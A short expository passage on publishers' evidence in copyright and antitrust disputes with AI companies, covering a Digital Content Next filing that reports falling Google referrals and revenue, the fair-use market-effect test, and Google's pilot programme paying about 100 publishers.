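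Publishers have also used their evidence in copyright cases. Press Gazette's *AI content retrieval 'already eating away' at publisher businesses, court told* (2026) describes a filing that Kint's organization, Digital Content Next, made in October to support the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The group had repeated its survey of Google referrals and found an average fall of 22% in a year, compared with 10% the year before. Its members' total revenue fell by 5% in 2025. A court deciding whether copying is "fair use" considers the effect on the market for the copied work, so lost readers and licence fees can count directly, without proof that competition as a whole has suffered.

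Google's pilot programme for paying publishers covers roughly 100 of them, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), which cited a report by The Verge. After the dismissals, no US court order requires Google to expand or continue the pilot.
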